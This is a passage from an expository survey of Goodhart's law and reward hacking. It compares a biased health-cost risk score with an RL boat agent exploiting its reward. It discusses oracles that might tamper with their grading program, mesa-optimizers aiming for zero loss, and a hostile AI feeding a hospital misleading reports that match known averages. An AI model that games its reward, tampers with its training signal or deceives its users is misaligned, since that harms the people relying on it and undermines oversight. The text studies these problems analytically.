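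Part of the paper's reasoning about agents also applies to the health-cost score. Under its second theorem, which concerns reinforcement learning in a simulator, a policy is $\delta$-aligned with confidence $1-\nu$ if a person inspects at least $\log(1/\nu)/\delta$ sampled runs and finds every one acceptable. For example, about 300 clean runs give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs are bad. This works only if the person can recognize a bad run. The paper's counterexample is a chatbot that makes people happier by making them less intelligent, in a simulation that does not record intelligence. Someone checking the health-cost score against claims data would have had the same difficulty, because the data did not record need.

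### Whether a predictor could cheat

All of this assumes that the learner cannot interfere with its own training. Researchers argued over that assumption on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site, after Wei Dai posted *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), about AI systems that only answer questions, called oracles. Dai wrote that supervised training is safer than reinforcement learning because it rules out reward hacking, provided that two conditions hold. First, only an automated program may see the oracle's answer during training, and that program may only measure the distance between the answer and the label. Second, the label must come from a process that the answer cannot influence.

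Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied that this program is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so a sufficiently capable oracle might find a way to interfere with it. Turner said that even if the program were hard to hack, you would still be "running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you". Dai asked whether the risk was at least much smaller than with reinforcement learning.

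Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answered that gradient descent would not optimize for such interference. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a model in small steps that reduce its loss on the examples at hand. If the oracle did tamper with its grading, the goal of doing so would have to come from the trained model itself. A trained model that runs its own search for good outputs is called a mesa-optimizer, and the problem of matching its objective to the training objective is called inner alignment.

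Wei Dai then described two possible mesa-optimizers, one that tries to bring its answer close to the label and another that tries to make the grading program report a loss of zero. They behave identically as long as neither gets a chance to tamper, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. In a second comment, Dai added that even the first might try to close the distance by changing the label. A safe oracle would have to act as though it could not affect the label, even if it could, and Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

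Dai later replaced the original claim with a more modest one. A loss is usually simpler to compute than a reward and so harder to hack, though perhaps nobody should rely on that for safety. Supervised learning also does not explore, so it cannot find a hack by chance as reinforcement learning can. If a supervised model does hack its loss, the search for that hack has to happen inside the model, whereas in reinforcement learning the training process can also do the searching.

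The narrower claim is better because it explains how the boat could find its lagoon by trial and error, without assuming that the boat planned anything. Turner's worry applies to very capable models that learn by prediction, and there is no sign that a program that turns claims records into dollar figures is one of them. Fitting removes one source of search, and for a simple risk score that was probably the only one.

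Abram Demski, who also works on alignment, distinguished the two by the information in the feedback. In supervised learning, the feedback includes the output the system should have produced, and the update moves the system toward producing it. The same is true when a language model learns to predict text, although nobody has labeled the text by hand. A reward indicates only how well the chosen action did. If an agent takes action C and receives a reward of 10, that reward doesn't show that action B would have been better.

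Demski's criterion separates the imitator from the maximizer in the three-action example, which the theorem about learning from data could not do. It also addresses the point that prediction is formally a kind of reinforcement learning. Squared error can be written as a reward, $-(a-m)^2$, where $a$ is the prediction and $m$ is the label, but that reward peaks at the label and drops on either side, so overshooting always earns less than predicting the label itself. This holds as long as the prediction does not affect the label. The health-cost score received this sort of correction, with the bill in the records as the output it should have given.

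### Worse than the policy it replaced

Some writers count the health-cost score as reward hacking, and whether they are right depends on the definition. Under a strict definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022), restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Spending and need easily meet this condition, because giving a sick patient's place to a healthier one with larger bills raises spending and lowers need. But almost any imperfect proxy would meet it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that knowing a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the resulting policy does good or harm.

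Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more demanding definition with two conditions. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy $\pi_0$, which is what made it look like a reasonable proxy. A policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy must then do worse than the base policy on the true goal:

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{\pi_0}(M, G) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G] < \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[G]$$

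Under the second condition, a result counts as a hack only if the designer would have been better off keeping the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues set this threshold because optimizing a proxy often gives mediocre results, and they do not want to call every mediocre result a hack.

One of their test cases resembles the health-cost score, but with an agent in place of a predictor. The agent sets insulin doses in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The two correlate under an ordinary dosing policy, but when the researchers optimized the proxy without restraint, the true reward fell from about −73,000 to −599,000. The true reward fell below the base policy's in all five of their test environments, and they propose keeping the new policy close to the base policy to prevent this.

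The three-action example fails the first condition because C is so bad that, even at one action in a thousand, it makes the correlation between proxy and goal slightly negative, at −0.12. If C is ten times rarer, with B making up the difference, the correlation is 0.77 and the example qualifies. The maximizer picks C in both versions, so making the exploit rarer makes the proxy look better on past behavior but no safer to maximize.

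Laidlaw and colleagues cite the audit of the health-cost score in their introduction as a real-world harm of reward hacking, but it is less clear whether the case meets their own definition. One can treat the hospital's enrollment rule as the policy. Enrolling the patients with the highest predicted spending is the best available rule for finding expensive patients, so the rule is optimized for the proxy in that limited sense. Spending and sickness are also correlated, but the case lacks the base policy that the definition requires.

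A lottery is the easiest baseline to test. The patients who enrolled made up 1.3% of the audited sample and had 3.3% of its active chronic conditions, about two and a half times the share expected from a lottery. By that comparison, no hacking occurred. Obermeyer and colleagues also simulated enrolling the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions, which would have made the program 29.2% Black, compared with 17.2% if it had enrolled those with the highest predicted costs. That shows a better rule existed, but it was not the rule the hospital had used before.

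The doctors' own choices don't supply the missing baseline either, because the doctors were already using the score, and we don't know what they would have done without it. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's actual enrollment rate, 18.3% of those enrolled would have been Black. The actual figure was 19.2%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

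Referral by doctors is the most realistic base policy. In *Comparison of physician referral and insurance claims data-based risk prediction*, Freund, Gondan and colleagues (2013) call it the default route into care management in most health systems. They asked doctors at ten German practices to pick patients for a planned program, and separately ran commercial software that predicted the risk of hospitalization. The doctors alone picked 203 patients, the software alone picked 281, and both picked another 30. No program ran during the following year, so the researchers could see what happened to each group without it.

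The software's patients went into hospital 80% more often than the doctors' patients, and 10% of them died, compared with 2%. The software was therefore better at finding the sickest people. But hospitalizations had been rising by 34% a year among the doctors' patients and falling by 15% among the software's. Freund and colleagues suggest that the doctors were spotting people about to get worse, who may gain more from extra care than people who are already very ill. If so, the doctors may have been better at choosing people who would benefit. The software predicted hospitalization instead of cost, and the study did not compare racial groups, so it cannot replace the missing baseline.

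Other work leaves the same uncertainty. *Primary care practices' ability to predict future risk of expenditures and hospitalization* reports that algorithms predicted cost and unplanned care better than clinical intuition did, and that human review improved the predictions further. The cost result, at least, is an advantage on the proxy. Shadmi and Freund (2013), in *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions*, warn that either method can be unfair, because doctors may favor patients they know well and prediction models may be biased toward those who have used more care in the past.

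To settle this, researchers would need enrollment data from before and after hospitals adopted the score, or better, from hospitals randomly assigned to adopt it. They would need to measure how sick the enrolled patients were and how much they benefited, separately for Black and White patients. They would also need to decide in advance how much weight the goal gives to equal treatment, since a score could find sicker patients overall and still widen the racial gap. If doctors' referrals were just as unequal, the score would not count as reward hacking under this definition, even if it was unfair.

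## The case that the difference is one of degree

Fitting a score and searching for reward are different kinds of training, but the hospital also used its score to select patients. It ranked them by predicted spending and put the top 3% forward for the program, which is a simple form of maximizing. This suggests a third view, that the two cases differ only in how strongly each optimized its proxy. The hospital optimized weakly, by choosing among patients it already had, while the boat's training optimized much more strongly.

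Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization moved a language model by its KL divergence from the base policy. That scale doesn't apply to the score's training, but it gives a rough idea of how gently the hospital's enrollment rule optimizes. A rule that takes only the top fraction $\alpha$ of patients has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from a lottery among the same patients, or 3.5 nats for the top 3%. Picking the best of about 90 answers moves a language model equally far from its base policy.

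### From predicting to picking

Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, starts from curve fitting. For example, a curve might be fitted to people's ratings of various courses of action, and a penalty on complicated curves can prevent overfitting. But choosing the action with the highest predicted rating favors both good actions and actions that the curve overrates. The chosen action therefore tends to turn out worse than predicted, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

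A commenter objected that the curse need not lead to a wrong choice. If every prediction is equally noisy, the highest one is still the best bet, and the chooser just expects too much from it. Steiner agreed, but replied that a fitted curve's predictions are not equally noisy, because all the plausible curves agree near the data but diverge far from it. The highest predictions can therefore come from where the model has the least data. For a hospital, those would be predictions for patients unlike most of the people in its records.

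Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, call the combination of predicting and picking "predictive optimization", which they define as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and then making decisions about them on that basis. A college does this when it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not when it trains a model to copy its admissions officers, because that model predicts no future outcome. The researchers drew 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages and studied eight closely, including Optum's ImpactPro, the health-cost score.

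The "optimization" in Wang and colleagues' term refers to tuning a decision rule for accuracy, which is a form of fitting. They treat a mismatch between the target and what people care about as a separate flaw from Goodhart's law, which they discuss only in terms of people gaming a score. For ImpactPro, they report concrete evidence of a mismatch but only partial or circumstantial evidence of gaming. They leave open what a cutoff does to a mismatched target when nobody games the score.

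Social scientists often use proxies, but mostly to study groups, while risk scores are used to make decisions about individuals. Random errors tend to cancel in a group average, but not among people chosen for their high scores, because a large positive error makes a person more likely to be chosen.

### What a cutoff does to the errors

The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the proxy be $M = G + \xi$, where $\xi$ is the error, and let $G$ and $\xi$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the variation in $M$ then comes from error, so among people with a score of $m$ the average goal value is $m/2$. If someone chooses the top fraction $\alpha$ by $M$, the average goal value among those chosen is

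$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid \text{top } \alpha \text{ by } M] = \rho\,\frac{\phi(z_\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

Here $\rho = 1/\sqrt{2}$ is the correlation between $M$ and $G$, $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Choosing directly by $G$ would give the same expression without $\rho$.

| Share chosen | Average $M$ | Average $G$, chosen by $M$ | Average $G$, chosen by $G$ | Shortfall |
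|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 3% | 3.21 | 1.60 | 2.27 | 0.66 |
| 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 3.37 | 0.99 |

A stricter cutoff selects better people, so the goal rises with each row of the table, but so does the shortfall. The average error is zero in the whole population, 0.56 in the top half, and 1.60 in the top 3%. In the fitting-versus-searching argument, search was the cause of this widening gap between proxy and goal, but here a cutoff alone produces it.

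The proxy also becomes less informative among the people it selects. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 in the whole population, 0.52 in the top half and 0.33 in the top 3%. A hospital could reasonably use such a score to decide whom to admit, but should not put much trust in its ranking of the patients admitted.

Strictness has more serious effects when the labels are biased. Take two groups of equal size with the same distribution of $G$, and suppose the proxy reads 0.3 too low for everyone in one of them. Selecting on $G$ itself would give each group half the places at any cutoff. With the biased proxy, the under-measured group gets 46% of the places when the top half is admitted, 38% at the top 3%, and 33% at the top 0.1%. The proxy and its bias are the same at every cutoff. The disparity grows because each further step into the tail of a normal curve reduces the number of people remaining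 by a larger proportion, so a fixed handicap excludes a larger share of those who would otherwise clear a high bar.

Those who get in despite the handicap are better qualified on average. At the 3% cutoff, their average goal value is 1.68, compared with 1.54 for the other group. Similarly, the Black patients at the hospital's cutoff were sicker than the White patients there. A hospital that halved its places would therefore probably worsen the disparity without changing the score. Checking only whether the model had learned its labels correctly would not reveal this.

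### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) offer a more detailed vocabulary in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

| Kind | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high proxy values also chooses large errors | Selection |
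| Extremal | At extreme values, the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did in ordinary cases | Selection |
| Causal | Someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal | An intervention |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other aims responds to the choice of proxy | A second agent |

The normal example shows the regressional effect, which they say no one can avoid with an imperfect measure. The extremal effect can arise because the model was too simple from the start. A straight line may fit the observed cases well because the true relationship curves only slightly there, and then fail at the extremes, where the curve matters. The effect can also arise from a change of regime, where the proxy relates to the goal differently beyond some point. The measurement may go wrong, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, or the underlying process may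 change, as the relationship between wind speed and height does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A causal effect occurs, for example, when a teacher changes the grades on a test, which raises the measure without teaching the students anything.

The standard adversarial example is a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. More generally, a regulator rewards an agent for a metric, and the agent finds and begins to change some cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. Manheim and Garrabrant don't discuss the boat, but it fits this description well. The designers rewarded points, and the agent found a source of points that ordinary racing had hardly used.

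The classification only partly supports the degree view. A hospital's cutoff is enough to produce regressional and extremal effects, so a risk score and an agent have those in common. Causal effects require someone to change something in the world, which even a very strict cutoff doesn't do. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of all these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, but applying more power to a list of patients only shortens the list.

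### When a stricter cutoff stops helping

In the normal example, strictness never hurts the goal. That depends on the tail of the error, which is how quickly the chance of an error shrinks as its size grows. Normal tails are thin, so enormous errors are extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze thicker tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They also write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, and in most of their results the error $\xi$ is independent of the goal $G$.

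| Goal | Error | As the cutoff gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the proxy among those chosen slowly fades |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | The goal rises and then stays level |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | The goal rises, then falls back toward the average of the whole pool |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The goal keeps rising, and the correlation approaches 1 |

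The reason is that the distribution of errors determines how much a candidate's quality helps it clear the bar. With normal errors, the advantage of a candidate whose goal value is 1 over one whose value is 0 grows without limit as the bar rises. With exponential errors, the advantage stops growing once the bar is high enough. With power-law errors, it shrinks toward zero. If the density of the error falls off as $x^{-3.5}$, the better candidate is 5.7 times as likely to clear a bar of 2, 1.27 times as likely to clear a bar of 11, and only 1.03 times as likely to clear a bar of 101. Nearly every candidate that clears a bar of 101 does so because of a huge error, and huge errors are about as common among bad candidates as among good ones.

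For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, choosing a fraction no smaller than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. The smallest fraction would be the top 48% with a correlation of 0.9, and the top 14% with a correlation of 0.99. A hospital that wanted to choose 3% would need a correlation above 0.999, which no measure of sickness is likely to reach.

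This rule is probably too strict for the health-cost score, because it comes from cases where the goal has a fixed upper limit. When the goal, like the error, has a power-law tail, the decline can start much later. In one example, it began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million, even though the error had the thicker tail. The audit also suggests that the hospital's cutoff still helped, since the enrolled patients had about two and a half times as many chronic conditions as patients chosen by lottery would have had.

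The harm is also limited when the error is independent of the goal. A better candidate is at least as likely to make the cutoff as a worse one, so the people chosen are on average at least as good as the pool they came from. A cutoff that is too strict may lose everything a milder one would have gained, but it does no worse than a lottery. If a lottery is the baseline, selection with independent errors never counts as reward hacking under the definition Laidlaw and colleagues proposed.

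Selecting by the proxy can do worse than choosing at random only if the proxy's error is related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal value is lowest. As the cutoff on the proxy rises, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study such dependence further. When goal and error are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, they find that for a high cutoff $m$

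$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between the proxy and the goal. If it is positive, a stricter cutoff raises the average goal value, so with normal distributions, dependence between the error and the goal does no damage alone. In the other example, the goal cannot fall below zero, and the error follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. The average goal value then falls to zero as the cutoff rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the error is thinner, so one has to know which candidates have the large errors as well as how thick the tail is.

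Papers label these outcomes differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among the chosen options goes to zero, and strong if it turns negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi focus mainly on the value of the goal. They call the effect benign if the correlation fades but the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. A goal between 0 and 1 with an independent power-law error is therefore a strong case under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition but a weak one under Majka and El-Mhamdi's. Maier and colleagues reserve "benign" for goals whose tails are thicker than those of the error.

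The three-action example from the argument about searching has an error of the dangerous kind. Suppose a fixed pool of 1,000 actions from the base policy contains 980 of action A (proxy 6, goal 6), 19 of B (proxy 7, goal 7) and one of C (proxy 10, goal 0). The average goal value is 6.01 for the whole pool, 6.43 for the top 30 actions by proxy, 6.65 for the top 20 and 0 for the single top action. A cutoff as strict as the hospital's improves the average somewhat, and a much stricter one does as badly as the maximizer, although the two cutoffs differ only in how many actions they keep.

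A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang supports the same conclusion. They drew 100,000 candidate algorithms for recommending content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the algorithm shows. The measure used to compare the algorithms underestimated this drift but still had a 0.8 correlation with the user's true satisfaction. The algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best one in the pool had a true satisfaction of 56,539. They caution that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that choosing from a fixed pool can go badly wrong, as the degree view holds.

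### Trading away what nobody measured

Applying a cutoff selects among candidates without changing them, but an agent can also move resources from one use to another. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this. In the model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the state to raise the proxy.

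Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its floor. If one of these attributes were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

In their example, the designer of a content feed cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two. Total utility rises, levels off, and then drops below where it started. The same happens when any other pair of the four attributes is used as the proxy.

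The second theorem gives a condition, called compactness, under which such losses have no limit. In this model, compactness at a given level of utility means that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or falling below that level. If this holds at every level, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

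Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because of the proviso about floors, since a floor may be high enough to prevent any loss. It is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's example has two attributes, $x$ and $y$, neither of which can go below zero. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. An agent that maximizes $x$ reduces $y$ to zero and ends with $x = \log_2 19$, for a true utility of about 4.25. This is a loss if the agent starts at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a gain if it starts at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

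Utility along the way matters as well as utility at the end. Suppose the agent increases $x$ until it runs out of resources, and only then starts to cut $y$. Starting from (2, 2), utility rises from 4 to 6 before falling to 4.25. Starting from (3, 3), it rises from 6 to 6.58 before falling to the same 4.25. In both cases, an agent that stopped in time would have raised utility, as the degree view predicts.

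Neth replaces compactness with two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every state that is best by the true utility, at least one uncounted attribute is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches the best state.
- **Actual Balance:** some uncounted attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

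Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, while Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Actual Balance resembles Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that a hacking policy do worse than the policy it replaced. It gives a sensible reason to worry most about proxies where things already go fairly well, because there is more to lose. Neth notes that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins.

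*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar conclusion about capability. Unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information about the true reward into the proxy, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it will bring about catastrophe. But the paper also proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designers can supply, some proxy exists that improves on the present state of affairs, as long as the agent's capabilities are limited enough. (This assumes that some of the policies available without the information are better than others.)

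These models fit the idea of a harmful dose, but they describe agents, not cutoffs. The first theorem assumes that the agent can always trade a little of an uncounted attribute for a little more of a counted one. A hospital choosing patients from a list cannot make such trades. It cannot make a patient healthier in exchange for a larger bill, so the patients at the top of the list may be both very expensive and very sick. The hospital's ranking omits need but does not push it to a minimum.

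### Supervised updates from a reward

The degree view has another argument, which concerns the algorithms themselves. If reinforcement learning can reproduce supervised learning exactly, it is hard to see how one could be safe and the other dangerous. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show how to do it for supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model learns to imitate recorded answers. Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $y^*$ be the recorded answer. The supervised update follows the gradient of $\log \pi(y^* \mid x)$, and

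$$\nabla \log \pi(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right].$$

The right-hand side is a standard reinforcement-learning update. The model samples an answer and gets a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. The update divides this reward by the probability of the answer. The two sides are equal because the model samples the recorded answer with probability $\pi(y^* \mid x)$, which cancels the division. *GFT* (2026) repeats the derivation and calls supervised fine-tuning a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward.

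Wu and colleagues think the division is a defect, because it produces enormous updates when the model assigns the recorded answer a low probability. They remove it by multiplying the loss by that probability. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.0%, while the modified version raised it to 31.6%. Changing this one term moved the method some way from imitation toward reinforcement learning, though the model still learned only from recorded answers.

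The equivalence also works in the other direction. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) look at the usual way of training language models on tasks with right and wrong answers. The model writes several answers, a checker marks them, and weighted supervised updates adjust the model. Davis and Recht conclude that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the examples. They also describe an impractical way to do supervised learning by drawing answers from the model until one matches the recorded answer, then training on that match.

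These results rule out drawing the line by algorithm name, but the difference in feedback that Demski pointed out remains. Reinforcement learning with an exact-match reward is as tame as imitation because the model cannot increase its reward by departing from the record, whereas the boat's reward had no such limit.

### Cases outside the pool

The degree view is harder to defend for the exception that Davis and Recht mention, that the model generates its own examples. A cutoff can make a type of case more common among those chosen only up to a limit. If the hospital takes the top 3%, no type of patient can be more than about 33 times as common among those chosen as in the whole pool. A type of patient who isn't in the pool won't be chosen at any cutoff.

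A defender of the degree view can answer that search is just repeated selection. Manheim and Garrabrant give evolution as an example of selection in which each new set of candidates comes from those selected before. Reinforcement learning is similar. The policy produces behavior, training favors whatever scored well, and the changed policy produces the next batch. On this account, even the strangest exploit had a tiny probability from the start.

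But repetition greatly affects what the process can find. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps in a row, each step earns points, and the base policy takes each step with a probability of one in ten. The whole sequence turns up on average once in ten billion runs. Picking the best of 1,000 runs will typically yield one that completes about three steps. If training instead makes each rewarded step almost certain before going on to the next, each step takes about ten tries to find, so the process reaches the full exploit after about a hundred tries.

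If the proxy rewarded only the complete sequence, repetition would help very little. Davis and Recht similarly argue that training on correct answers cannot make progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce any. So search goes furthest beyond selection when the proxy rewards partial progress toward an exploit, as it did in the lagoon, where the boat earned points for every target it hit.

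Going outside the pool isn't always harmful. Steiner gives the example of Atari Breakout, where agents trained to maximize the score learn clever tricks and play very well. The score is a good enough proxy there, and the game is small enough that it contains no perverse way to win. The designers could not have distinguished Breakout from the boat race in advance by how strongly the agents were optimized. They would have needed to know what the agent could reach and how the proxy would rate it.

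The boat race shows that the two processes can produce very different results with the same proxy. A program that picked the highest-scoring game from a set of human recordings would probably have returned a good race. It could have returned a boat circling in a lagoon only if a player had done that in one of the recordings, whereas the agent could produce the behavior itself.

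## Does a closer fit to a biased label do more harm?

The argument that fitting and searching fail in different ways treats the harm from fitting as more or less fixed, which is right for one model with one set of inputs. A well-trained model copies the label's average error, and enlarging that error would not improve the fit. But developers who want a closer fit usually add inputs, collect more examples or build a larger model, rather than just training the same model for longer. Each of these changes can affect how much of the label's error ends up in the predictions.

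### Adding inputs

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label is a proxy, an extra input can worsen the prediction of the true outcome, even though it never worsens the best possible prediction of the label. This undercuts a common reason for giving a model every available input, which is that useful inputs will help and useless ones will do nothing.

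Their main example is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but developers train the scores to predict later arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, where it takes fewer offenses to build up that record. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer crimes and is less likely to commit another. But the police are also more likely to arrest that person again. A model that uses the neighborhood will predict arrests better, but it will give the higher score to the person less likely to commit another crime.

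The general rule concerns people who are alike on all the other inputs. If, among them, the new input correlates positively with the label and negatively with the true outcome, or the other way round, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. (The rule assumes that the best prediction of the label is linear in the new input.) To see why, let $f_x$ be the best prediction of the label from the existing inputs $x$, and $f_{xz}$ the best prediction once the developer adds $z$. The effect on the squared error for the true goal $G$ is

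$$\mathbb{E}[(f_{xz}-G)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(f_x-G)^2] = V - 2C,$$

where $V$ is the improvement in fit to the label, and $C$ is the average covariance between the new prediction and the true goal among people with the same $x$. If the label is the goal, $C$ equals $V$ and the error falls by $V$. If the two correlations have opposite signs, $C$ is negative and the error must rise.

Opposite signs are enough to make an input harmful, but they aren't necessary. In the linear case, the formula implies that an input does harm whenever its covariance with the goal is less than half its covariance with the label.

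Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with a small model of arrests and behavior in two periods, in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and behavior each affect arrests with a coefficient of 0.4, and a person's behavior in one period has a covariance of 0.4 with behavior in the next. If the neighborhood has no effect on behavior, the model's equations give these results:

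| | Past arrests only | Past arrests and neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in predicting arrests | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Squared error in predicting behavior | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| Correlation between score and behavior | 0.16 | 0.03 |

By squared error, the score that predicts arrests better is worse at predicting behavior than giving everyone the same average score, which would produce an error of 1. It also barely ranks people by how they will behave. The correlations have opposite signs only when the neighborhood's effect on behavior is below about 0.09, but including the neighborhood raises the error whenever that effect is below about 0.38.

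Models are harder to compare on real data, because nobody observes the true outcome. The researchers trained two models to predict rearrest, using 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They then simulated future offending under a range of assumptions about how it differs between districts. The smaller model was better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and the larger one was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which assumption is correct, so a developer has to justify one on other grounds.

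The health-cost case allows a more direct test because its auditors released synthetic data that include patients' later health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 inputs and a smaller one using only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model left out past spending and demographic details. It selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year at every program size, and it also selected more Black patients. Adding past spending had improved the cost predictions by capturing more of the factors that made cost a poor measure of need.

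How much bias a model takes from its labels also depends on how clearly the inputs reveal who belongs to which group. Islev, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this with 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding $b$ points on average to men's scores and subtracting $b$ from women's. If the bias depends only on gender, a model that fits these labels perfectly takes on an extra bias of

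$$2b \times (\text{how strongly the inputs reveal gender}).$$

The second factor is how much the estimated probability that an applicant is male changes when someone rewrites the application with a man's name, pronouns and so on instead of a woman's. This factor was 91.2%, even though the models worked from embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarize a text, and did not receive gender as an input. With $b$ at 2.5, the labels favored men by 5 points, and the predictions reproduced about 4.6 of those points.

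Islev and colleagues also trained models on 396 specific measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and years of work experience. These models predicted the biased scores less accurately than the embeddings did, but predicted the true scores more accurately. The researchers created the bias themselves, in a simple form, so the effect may be a different size in real admissions. Still, as in the policing and health examples, the models that fit the label less closely fit the goal better.

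### A predictor that lies

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) uses a model from economic theory to analyze another reason extra inputs can be dangerous. A hospital chooses which patient attributes to show an AI, and the AI reports how the need for treatment varies with them. The hospital doesn't know whether the AI is trying to help or to do harm. Its only protection is that the report must agree with what the hospital already knows, such as the overall share of patients who need the treatment.

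In their opening example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for 60%. The hospital gains 1 for each patient it treats successfully, loses 1 for each it treats unsuccessfully, and gets 0 for each it doesn't treat. Without more information it treats nobody, because treating everyone would give an average of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$ per patient. Suppose the hospital then shows the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group happens to contain exactly the patients the treatment would help.

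- A helpful AI reports this. The hospital treats the smaller group, and its average payoff is 0.4.
- A hostile AI reports that the treatment works for nobody in the smaller group and for two-thirds of the larger one. Since $0.6 \times 2/3 = 0.4$, the report agrees with the known average. The hospital treats the larger group, helps no one, and gets −0.6.

The attribute raises the best outcome from 0 to 0.4 and lowers the worst from 0 to −0.6. The hospital can limit the risk by choosing an attribute that singles out fewer patients. If it singles out only 10%, the payoff lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The AI can no longer trick the hospital into treating the other 90%, because the hospital would do so only if it believed that at least half of them would benefit. That would be 45% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 40% benefit.

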